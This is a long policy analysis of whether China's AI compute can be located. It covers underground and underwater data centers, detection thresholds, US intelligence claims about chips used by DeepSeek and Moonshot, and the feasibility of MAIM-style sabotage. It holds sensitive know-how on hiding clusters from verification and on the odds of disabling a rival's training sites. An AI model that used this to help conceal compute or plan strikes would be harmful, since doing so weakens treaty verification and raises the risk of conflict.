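In 2018 the Guizhou government said Huawei also planned a data center in the province's caves. State television footage of the hill showed no construction. Outside China, companies have considered old bunkers and missile silos, and one was turning a disused Norwegian mine into a very large data center. An underground site is therefore not in itself a sign of military or secret work.

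Tencent's tunnels also provide no evidence about military computing. The largest cluster in the military procurement records that WireScreen reviewed would need only about 6 megawatts, even on generous assumptions. It could fit underground, but its size isn't evidence that it is there. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advise governments not to put AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, because that would make verification much harder. The recommendation applies to all countries and is not a finding about China.

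### Modules on the seabed

HiCloud, a subsidiary of the marine technology company Highlander, runs China's underwater data centers. Its first commercial site, off Lingshui on the southern island of Hainan, has two steel modules about 35 metres down. Reported start dates for the first module range from December 2022 to December 2023. In February 2025, HiCloud added the second, which has room for over 400 servers.

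About ten companies had signed up to use the Hainan site for AI training and inference, industrial simulation, game development and marine research, according to Xinhua's *China launches pioneering underwater intelligent computing cluster in Hainan* (2025). Data Center Dynamics' *China's underwater data center expanded* notes that HiCloud has not disclosed the hardware. Xinhua's *World's first wind-powered commercial underwater data center project launched in Shanghai* (2025) puts the site's capacity at over 675 petaflops. If that figure is for 16-bit computation, it is equivalent to the capacity of about 680 H100s, or less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus.

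HiCloud's second site, about 10 kilometres off Shanghai, went into service in the first half of 2026. Its servers sit in a 1,950-ton underwater cabin, and a 32-metre steel platform above the water holds the power equipment, according to Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026). The platform makes the site easy to see. The site has AI chips of some kind, as Lin-gang Special Area's official account, *World's first underwater data center drives sustainable computing* (2026), mentions GPU servers for labelling data and developing Chinese language models.

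The 24-megawatt capacity given in the same account is the planned total for both phases, and as of June 2026 HiCloud had not started building the second. The working phase has 2.3 megawatts and 192 racks, or about 12 kilowatts per rack. That is roughly enough to run one eight-H100 server per rack, so the site could hold about 1,500 H100e.

The stated motives for putting data centers underwater are saving energy and land. Li Zhen, a professor at Tsinghua University, told China Daily (*Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center*, 2026) that cooling takes about a third of a conventional data center's electricity but would take only a tenth underwater. The developers say the Shanghai design uses 22.8% less electricity overall. But HiCloud pays about 0.75 yuan per kilowatt-hour there, more than twice the price in Ulanqab, so a developer looking for cheap training power would still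 pay less inland. *China is commercializing energy-efficient underwater data centers*, from the German research institute MERICS, describes such sites as a small but strategic part of China's infrastructure.

### Heat, power and chip deliveries

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the operator has to remove that heat as fast as the chips produce it. Rock conducts heat too slowly to carry it away, so even a data center inside a hill needs air or water for cooling, and the heated air or water must come out somewhere.

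The amount of air gives a sense of scale. If air warms by 10°C as it passes through the halls, each cubic metre removes about 12,000 joules:

Air needed per second = heat output in watts ÷ 12,000

For a site of 20 megawatts, that is about 1,700 cubic metres per second. At 5 metres per second, the warm air needs 330 square metres of openings. A 500-megawatt site needs 25 times as much of everything:

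| | 20 MW | 500 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing warm air, per second | 1,700 cubic metres | 42,000 cubic metres |
| Openings for that air | 330 square metres | 8,300 square metres |
| Floor space for densely packed AI servers | 4,000 square metres | 100,000 square metres |
| Ascend 910Cs, at Horinger's power use | 12,000 | 310,000 |
| Compared with all data center power use in Ulanqab | 2% | 54% |

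Water can replace much of the cooling air, but then the site needs cooling towers, or a river or sea to take the heat. Floor space is less of an obstacle. At the density in the table, Tencent's tunnels would have room for about 150 megawatts of AI servers, though there is no evidence that their power supply or cooling could support that many.

A 20-megawatt data center can pass for a factory or large hospital, many of which also have big cooling systems and a steady power supply. A 500-megawatt site needs major power lines or its own power station, and years of fuel if it burns any. Its builders also have to excavate or construct far more space and bring in far more equipment, and hiding one of these traces would not hide the others.

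Sales figures alone would not reveal even the larger site to public researchers. Filling it would take 310,000 chips, more than a third of the AI chips that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025, but the amount of Huawei compute that researchers already can't locate is greater than those chips would provide. The smaller site would take 1.5% of the shipments.

A state could divide 500 megawatts among 25 sites of 20 megawatts. Each site would be easier to hide, but the total heat would stay the same, and 25 groups of builders, suppliers and technicians might reveal something.

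### How visible sites of different sizes are

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) tried to find the size below which a data center blends in with ordinary buildings. They compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, then used equipment specifications, American building statistics and earlier research to work out what a site of each size would look like. They did not search for any real facility.

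| Size | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Similar ordinary buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Standard air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have such units |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, against 3% of smaller ones |

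The smallest site would fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt site stands out because it needs only about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. Cooling towers are a much weaker clue if the chips share a large building, where such towers are common. Chinese buildings may also differ from American ones.

Electricity records have similar limits. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses many in China. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants can draw power as steadily as data centers, and some American cryptocurrency mines use up to 500 megawatts. An investigator would also need records from Chinese utilities. A data center's load may not be steady, either. In a May 2026 test, China Telecom cut power use at a facility in Shanghai's Lingang area by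 75% by moving computing work to Xinjiang, according to Caixin Global.

Other methods help little. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster, so monitoring the cluster's outside connections would reveal very little. Seismic and acoustic sensors could help confirm a suspected underground site, but only from nearby.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, if nobody tries to hide them, sites with at least 10,000 H100e are mostly detectable and smaller ones are much harder to detect. They can't rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think concealing 100,000 would be difficult.

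The 10,000 threshold rests mainly on one experiment by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose program searched satellite images for data centers. It recognised every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A useful program must also rarely flag other buildings by mistake, because wrongly flagging 1% of a million buildings would give analysts 10,000 false leads to check.

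Most of the 52 large facilities in the industry ministry's count should exceed Clymer's 10-megawatt threshold for detection, but Epoch AI has published measurements for only a few Chinese sites. Some detectable sites may therefore not have been found.

The threshold in H100e also depends on which chips the site uses, because a 10-megawatt site can hold more than twice as much compute with newer Nvidia chips as with Huawei's.

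Koopmanschap and Barten also suggest that the largest hidden cluster could contain at most about a million AI chips, because researchers can trace the rest of the world's supply to an owner. This limit does little to help a rival find China's compute, since a chip with a known owner can still be at an unknown location.

### A large training run underwater

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a training run on 100,000 H100e under the sea. It reviews existing projects, often relying on the builders' own figures, and makes rough engineering estimates. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, spread across 75 to 100 modules of 2 megawatts each. HiCloud has two modules off Hainan, and nobody has independently verified a fully submerged 2-megawatt module.

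Power and cooling would be manageable underwater, since undersea cables already carry much larger loads and seawater is a good coolant. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by cleaning or reconnecting a cable by hand, which they can't do inside a sealed module.

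Fewer parts may fail underwater. In Microsoft's Project Natick, which kept 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland for two years, the failure rate was about an eighth of that on land. Microsoft attributed this partly to the nitrogen inside the capsule, which prevents corrosion, and partly to nobody being there to bump into things. But those servers had no GPUs, and the nitrogen would not prevent the faults in optical connections that affect large clusters. Microsoft ended the project in 2024.

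A state could install many spare chips and connections to make up for the difficulty of repairs underwater, though this would be expensive and cause long delays. Training methods that tolerate breakdowns would make this easier, as would using the modules only to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, because those chips don't need to stay synchronised. The repair problem is therefore a strong objection to one huge conventional training run underwater, but a weaker one to using the modules in a supporting role.

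Once the site was running, outsiders would have trouble finding it:

- The sea would spread the heat so widely that the surface would usually warm by less than its natural variation. SatVu's new heat-sensing satellite would not solve this, because it isn't built to measure absolute sea temperatures.
- Transformers hum at a steady pitch, which underwater microphones might pick up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. China's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres, so the sensors would probably have to be inside them. Ships and wind farms make similar sounds.
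- Neither cameras nor radar on satellites can see a module 30 metres down.

Construction would be much easier to spot. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the necessary power cables. Satellites can track these ships and photograph the yards that build pressure vessels. But someone has to be looking at the time, and unusual activity may be hard to recognise in China because its major shipyards already build submarines. Repair ships would offer further chances of detection.

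Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are possible but a much harder way to evade an agreement than underground sites or ordinary-looking industrial buildings. Technicians can reach equipment underground or in an industrial building, and building those sites attracts less attention than a fleet of ships. The study doesn't estimate how likely outsiders would be to find either kind of site, so it mostly shows that a search shouldn't concentrate on the sea.

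### Tracking chips and people instead

Scher and Thiergart consider training runs split across sites. They estimate that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes, and think a state could probably hide it. Twenty such clusters would have 100,000 chips, so they recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret buildings.

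Scher and Thiergart's judgement is consistent with Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold, but the two papers are not independent, because both rely on the same 2023 study for the number of data centers of each size. Neither paper involved an attempt to hide or find a real cluster. Scher and Thiergart also assume a well-resourced government that already has the chips, which is a reasonable description of China.

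Chip tracking works best for hardware that hasn't been sold yet. In China it would have to cover smuggled chips and domestic ones, whose makers don't report to American officials. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, and the government would have to declare the chips already in use. An incomplete declaration could leave out the most important clusters.

People who work on a hidden data center are the other possible source of information. Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, think that building a data center underground or disguising it would usually cost more and involve more people than building it openly. An underwater project might also have to hire one of the few experienced companies. Each extra person could reveal the project, though Chinese secrecy law gives them strong reasons not to.

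The number of people who need to know may also fall. Meta credited 529 people for its Llama 3 models, and OpenAI credited 287 for GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI could take over much of this work, making whistleblowers and interviews less effective. Construction and maintenance crews would be harder to replace, but many would not need to know what the computers were for.

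## What US intelligence may know that the public does not

On February 23, 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. The official said the chips were probably clustered at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia but would not say how the government knew (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). This statement gives more reason than any other public statement to think that US agencies know more than outside researchers about where Chinese companies train their models.

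The official named a user, a type of chip and a purpose, but gave the location only as a region more than twice the size of France. DeepSeek's data center could be a building it owns or a few leased halls, and the official did not say whether the company had other clusters.

In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* had already reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwells. It relied on six unnamed sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*. The official could have learned about the user and the chips from the press, so the region was the main new detail.

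The official may also have had a political reason to talk. Washington was arguing over whether to sell H200s to China, and the full Reuters story, carried by Arab News, quotes a former Biden adviser who cites the claim in arguing about those sales. The official would not say how the claim might affect DeepSeek's chances of buying H200s.

### Later evidence about DeepSeek

DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. It released the model, V4, in April 2026, and in November an analysis of the published model supported the official's claim about the chips.

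A language model starts as a huge set of random numbers. Their exact values depend partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of them survive training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* recovered these traces and searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. The traces in the smaller version of V4 matched Nvidia's B200 or B300, which are Blackwell chips, and those in the larger version matched the GB200 or GB300, which are also Blackwells.

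The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, and chance alone should have produced a best match of about 8 sigma (sigma measures how far a result stands above random variation). The strongest results for the six Chinese models that matched Blackwells ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

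The traces identify the chips on which a developer began training a model. Those chips probably, but not certainly, did the rest of the training too. The traces can't show where the chips were. DeepSeek could have used Blackwell chips in Malaysia and left the same traces.

The official was therefore probably right about the chips. This makes the claim about Inner Mongolia only slightly more credible, because the press had already reported the chips and the government may have had a different source for the region.

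DeepSeek's job advertisements and its planned gigawatt site in Ulanqab show that the company is interested in Inner Mongolia, but don't confirm that its Blackwells were there. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a data center that DeepSeek was still building in September and planned to fill with Huawei chips. Unless part of that site was already running in February, the Blackwells must have been somewhere else.

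Unemployment Labs estimates that training the larger V4 took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months. That many chips would not need much room. At the power use per chip in Epoch AI's American data, they would draw about 5 megawatts, roughly 0.5% of what Ulanqab's data centers were using in early 2026. Even an analyst who knew the right city would have little chance of finding the hall that held them in satellite images.

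### Other official claims

American officials have made several other claims about Chinese compute, with mixed results.

In June 2025 a senior State Department official said that DeepSeek had large volumes of advanced Nvidia chips and had tried to get H100s through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully bought H800s. According to Asia Times, three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek did obtain H100s after the ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 that the head of an American AI company had claimed. These sources support the official on the type of chip, but the official gave no number that anyone could check.

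The same month, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Huawei reportedly shipped about 812,000. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Huawei could also finish chips using a stock of processors that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made earlier. But an analyst who took Kessler's figure as a limit on China's supply would have been wrong by a factor of four. Kessler was also defending the controls, and a low figure helped his case.

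In a July 2026 post, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and using other GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reproduces part of the post. Kratsios gave no evidence, but his claim is more specific than the one about DeepSeek, which came from an unnamed official.

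Other accounts put Moonshot's chips in different places. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* summarises a report by The Information, whose sources said Moonshot had used Blackwells in the data centers of two Chinese firms. Neither firm had enough, so Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers across data centers.

The trace in K3 matches a GB200 or GB300, which fits Kratsios's account better. Nvidia's eight-chip Blackwell servers normally contain B200s or B300s. But Moonshot seems to have used those chips too, since a small part of another of its models matches them. Documents reported in November show Moonshot renting 32 B300 servers in China, though the company disputes them (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At eight chips each, those servers would hold 256 chips, fewer than the 2,000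 to 3,000 that Unemployment Labs estimates K3 needed.

Kratsios and The Information's sources could each be describing part of what Moonshot did. If so, Moonshot trained K3 at more than one site, and an agency with a good source on the Thai cluster might have missed the clusters in China.

### What a state can collect

Governments have ways of learning about a data center that public researchers lack. Each is better at answering some questions than others:

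| Source | Where is the building? | Which chips? | Who uses them? | Do they train frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and thermal images | Best source | Hints from cooling and deliveries | No | No |
| Suppliers' records | First delivery address | Yes, for American chips | The buyer on paper | Rarely |
| Intercepted communications | If someone mentions it | If someone mentions them | Often | Sometimes |
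| Human sources | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they work on training |
| Computer intrusion | Sometimes | From inventories | From customer accounts | From records of what ran |

American spy satellites take sharper pictures than commercial ones. In 2019 President Trump posted a photograph of a failed Iranian rocket launch, and outside analysts judged that it showed details about 10 centimetres across, compared with 30 centimetres for the best pictures then on sale. More frequent pictures could also show lorries delivering equipment, but even the sharpest picture of a roof doesn't show which chips are under it.

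Courts and congressional committees can compel American companies to hand over records. In January 2026, the House committee on China used Nvidia's records to describe the company's work with DeepSeek, according to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that Nvidia helped DeepSeek with its use of H800s. Such records can be very detailed, but they are least useful for smuggled chips, because the buyers lie to the supplier. There are no equivalent American records for Huawei's chips.

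Computer intrusion can fill some of those gaps. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed in 2014 that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's network and copied a list of about 1,400 customers. A similar list today might show who has bought Ascend chips. But Huawei has had more than a decade to improve its security, and the public doesn't know whether the agency still has access.

Human sources could in principle answer all four questions, but they are hard to recruit and keep. Between 2010 and 2012, China killed or imprisoned as many as 20 of the CIA's sources, according to former American officials. In 2023 the agency's director said it was making progress in rebuilding its network.

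A state's advantage over the public is probably largest in knowing who uses the chips and for what, because commercial images and planning notices reveal so little about either. The advantage also varies by company, since an agency that can read one developer's email may know exactly where that developer trains its models and still know nothing about a competitor.

### Five past cases

Past intelligence on weapons programmes gives some idea of how far government and public knowledge can differ, and of how governments go wrong.

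| Case | When the public learned of it | What the US government knew by then | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's Fordow enrichment plant | September 2009 | It had suspected the site since about 2006 and was confident of its purpose in 2009 | None known |
| Chinese missile silo fields | June to August 2021 | It had apparently seen them already | None known about their location |
| Syria's reactor | After Israel bombed it in September 2007 | It had noticed the building by 2006 and learned its purpose in spring 2007 | Identified the reactor when it was nearly finished |
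| India's nuclear tests | May 1998 | It knew the test site but not that tests were coming | Missed the preparations |
| Iraq's supposed weapons | 2002 to 2003 | It was confident that Iraq had stockpiles, which did not exist | Believed false evidence |

Fordow is the clearest example of a government knowing about a site long before the public did. Iran built the plant inside a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. American, British and French agencies watched it for years and kept quiet. Their leaders announced it only after Iran learned its secret was out and informed international inspectors. In early 2009, a researcher using public sources would have had no good reason to think that Western governments knew of the site. But after finding suspicious tunnels, the agencies needed about three years to judge with confidence what they were for.

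Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, two researchers in California, found about 120 Chinese missile silos near Yumen in Gansu by studying commercial satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami a month later. US Strategic Command responded that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along. It had warned of a Chinese nuclear build-up without publishing the locations, so the remark suggests that it knew about the fields but doesn't prove that it knew about every one. In 2024, the press reported US assessments that the lids on some silos did not work properly, which outside analysts could hardly have learned from satellite images.

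Syria's reactor was a large building in open desert, in a country that American agencies were watching closely. The Syrians hid its shape behind plain outer walls and ran its cooling water through buried pipes. American satellite analysts noticed the building but could not identify it until Israel supplied photographs from inside. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, called this a significant failure in his memoirs. He asked President Bush how anyone could now trust the estimates of other countries' programmes.

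Even then, the CIA had high confidence only that the building was a reactor. It had low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, because it had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. Bush decided against bombing the reactor partly because of that low confidence. If US intelligence knew that a data hall in Inner Mongolia contained Blackwells, it would have similar doubts about whether they were training a frontier model.

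India's nuclear tests show why officials are reluctant to reveal how they know things. In 1995 American satellites detected preparations at the Pokhran test site, and the US ambassador used the evidence to press India to stop. Doing so also revealed to the Indians what the satellites could see. In 1998 they worked mostly at night and put their equipment back in place before morning, and US intelligence missed the preparations. A review led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that analysts had also assumed India's new government would not test, although its leaders had openly promised to make the country a nuclear power. The official who spoke to Reuters may have refused to explain the DeepSeek claim because the source was valuable or because it was weak, and outsiders can't tell which from the refusal alone.

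Before the Iraq war, US intelligence agencies reported weapons programs that did not exist. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that they had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, known as Curveball, who had made up his story. The commission also found that analysts had seen more activity at suspected chemical sites in 2002 partly because satellites had started photographing the sites more often. Analysts could easily make the same mistake with a data center that an agency had recently started watching more closely, since trucks come and go at every data center.

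These five cases don't give a success rate. The public knows about them because of a bombing, a test, a war or an announcement. The list leaves out sites that agencies have found and kept secret, as well as sites that nobody has found.

### How a data center differs

The nuclear comparison may overstate how well intelligence agencies can tell what a building is for. A missile silo or an enrichment plant has one main use, but an operator can switch AI chips between inference and training, so a correct judgement about a data hall can be out of date within a day. Blackwell chips are also much easier to move than a reactor. If smugglers could dismantle servers abroad and ship them to China, as The Information reported, DeepSeek could also move them to another province.

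China also has far more candidate sites than Iran did in 2009, when the agencies had to find one additional enrichment plant. It has dozens of large AI clusters, and DeepSeek's V4 apparently needed so few Blackwells that it could have used a much smaller cluster.

In other ways a commercial data center is easier for a state to learn about than a secret reactor. Most of its landlords, lenders, suppliers and customers have no particular reason to protect a military secret. Engineers work on the cluster from other cities, so their messages and logins travel over networks where an agency might intercept them. Companies also publish models that contain traces of the chips they used. A cluster run by the Chinese military would probably give an agency far fewer of these opportunities.

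### How much officials seem to know

American agencies could know where DeepSeek's chips are without the public knowing, as they did with Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow before it was publicly disclosed. They would have good reasons to keep the location secret, so the lack of public information is weak evidence that nobody outside China knows it.

But officials also seem to lack some information one might expect them to have. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 they were still worried that Chinese firms might have obtained Blackwells through subsidiaries abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's enforcement staff started to list the countries where Chinese companies rent chips only in August, a few days after Kratsios's post about Moonshot.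 The White House had not coordinated that post with the department. Researchers had been publishing estimates of this rented compute for months, without access to the cloud companies' customer records.

Licensing records have gaps too, even though lawful buyers should be the easiest to find. Two Chinese companies with clearance to buy restricted Nvidia chips had empty offices and unknown addresses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

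Most of this evidence concerns the Commerce Department, which enforces trade rules and doesn't necessarily see everything the intelligence agencies collect, so its ignorance doesn't show what other agencies know. The department was also at odds with the rest of the government. It normally drafts its own chip rules, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on remote access. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had stood in the way for months while other agencies pressed for action on Megaspeed, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. That suggests a dispute about policy as much as a lack of information.

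Both views can be right because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Agencies can learn a great deal about one company by concentrating on it, but to list every large cluster in China they would have to succeed against many companies at once. The lack of a public address for DeepSeek's Blackwells is therefore little evidence that US agencies don't have one. If they do, that would be only weak evidence that they could also find the clusters of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei or the Chinese military.

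## What the uncertainty means for a plan to disable China's frontier training

American agencies may know where one Chinese developer trains its models, but a plan to stop all of China's frontier training would require a nearly complete list of the sites that matter and a way to keep them out of action. Based on public evidence, no attacker could be confident of preventing a Chinese training run of moderate size. An attacker would have a better chance of delaying a run as large as the biggest American ones, but would risk war between two nuclear powers.

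### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. It argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field, could dominate all others. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to such control, and the prospect of sabotage should discourage states from seeking it. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

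MAIM requires different intelligence from MAD, which depends on retaliation that a state can direct at cities whose locations are well known. To carry out MAIM, a state has to stop a project before it succeeds, which means seeing it in time, distinguishing it from ordinary computing, reaching it and setting it back long enough to matter.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states can do this today. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Their description fits the largest campuses well, but it fits a 20-megawatt site much less well because a site that small can pass for a factory.

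Most of this debate is about China sabotaging American projects, since the United States is ahead. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considers the reverse in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He recommends a scenario exercise in which American officials would work out when and how to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at a wide variety of tasks. According to the Chinese news outlet 看看新闻, he also wants the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start assessing what intelligence they would need for strikes on Chinese data centers. That implies he doesn't think the answer is obvious.

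### Objections and replies

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, doubt that either country could carry out the threat. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The first objection depends on the number of targets. China has hundreds of data centers, but far fewer could host a very large training run.

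The most detailed criticism based on the intelligence problem is Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Arnold thinks states would focus too much on chips and data centers and miss advances in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025, needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A state could also raise a false alarm, for example by reading a large purchase of chips for a national cloud service as a race to superintelligence. Arnold adds that development will probably be spread over many companies and sites, and that Chinese AI companies are harder to infiltrate than Western ones.

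Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but rightly say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Their reply doesn't help a state find a rival's projects, though, and a threat to disable a project depends on good information about it. For the longer term, they propose making projects easier to see with inspections and checks on where chips are, most of which would need China's agreement.

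Timing is also in dispute. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the plan assumes a stage of progress that outsiders can monitor and interrupt. For Hendrycks and Khoja, that stage is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Abecassis thinks recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years by most projections. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither distinct nor observable, so even a slow transition might not give a clear signal.

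Critics also question whether the threat would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr note in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state that stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because a determined rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country would gain a decisive lead while the two are only months apart.

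Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later put numbers on the argument for a case where the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are one researcher's judgement and don't carry over to an American attack on China, which has less compute than the United States but at sites that are harder to find.

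### From a list of sites to a lasting effect

A plan to disable China's frontier training has to succeed at four steps:

1. Find the sites.
2. Work out which of them matter for frontier training.
3. Disable those sites.
4. Keep the training from resuming elsewhere.

Suppose ten sites matter, and an agency has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Its chance of finding all ten is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance falls quickly as the number of sites rises:

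| Sites that matter | Each found with 90% chance | With 95% | With 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 52 | 0.4% | 7% | 59% |

The last row uses the industry ministry's count of facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips. Not all of these facilities matter for frontier training, but an attacker who couldn't tell which ones do would have to treat them all as if they did.

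In practice, the chances of finding each site are not independent. If all ten sites belong to one company and an agency is reading that company's internal messages, it may find all of them or none. In that extreme case, a 90% chance of finding each site is also a 90% chance of finding all ten. Assuming independence therefore understates the attacker's chance of finding every site when good sources cover many of them. But it also leaves out the risk of a shared mistake. Analysts who rely on spotting rooftop cooling equipment, for example, could miss every site where the design keeps it out of view. And an agency with limited satellites and analysts may find one site only by neglecting another.

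The agency also doesn't know that the number is ten. If it has found nine sites, it can't easily tell whether those are all of them or nine of fifteen. Comparing separate searches gives a rough estimate of the total. If two independent searches find eight and seven sites, with six in common, the total is probably about nine (8 × 7 ÷ 6). But a site hidden well enough to escape one search is likely to escape the other, so this method tends to underestimate the total.

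The next step, knowing which sites matter, may be harder. Operators can switch chips between training and serving users, so an assessment can be out of date within days.

Uncertainty at each step reduces confidence in the whole plan. If an agency gave itself a 90% chance of having the full list of sites, 80% of having judged their uses correctly, 80% of disabling every site and 70% of preventing recovery, its overall chance of success would be about 40%. These numbers are invented, but few officials would claim higher ones based on public evidence.

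### What would be left

An attacker could do great damage without finding every chip, but the amount of compute that survives matters more. ChinaTalk estimates that 1.8 million H100e are in China. If an attack disabled 80% of them, 360,000 would remain, more than 20 times what a 16,000-chip run needs.

Most of the surviving chips would be unsuitable for frontier training. They would include H20s, older chips and chips in small clusters with slow connections, and they would belong to many owners. But a developer would need less than 5% of all the surviving chips. The Chinese government could also order cloud companies to hand over their best remaining chips, leaving less for ordinary users.

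The result depends heavily on the size of the run. For the three sizes worked out earlier, assuming H100s at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days:

| Operations in the run | H100e needed | Share of 360,000 survivors | Share of China's stock an attacker must disable before too little is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 4% | 99% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 163,000 | 45% | 91% |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 million | More than four times the survivors | About 10% |

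No plausible attack would make the smallest run impossible, but even modest losses would make the largest run impossible to finish within 90 days. The four sites that public researchers have measured hold about 18% of the compute in the central estimate, so losing them would rule out the largest run but leave about 1.5 million H100e for everything else.

China would also replace what it lost. Official figures show its AI capacity growing by 146% in the year to September 2026, so about 59% of the capacity it had by then was added in that year. If China kept adding the same amount each year, and its supply of chips survived, it could replace an 80% loss in about 16 months. The figures may overstate the growth, and an attack that started a war would disrupt supply and construction. But many finished halls in China are empty, so buildings would probably not be the main constraint on recovery.

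### The case for expecting sabotage to work

An attacker may only want delay. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold back dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something more stable, but they do not expect it to prevent superintelligence forever. When two countries are only months apart, setting one back by a year could decide which reaches a threshold first, or give both more time to negotiate.

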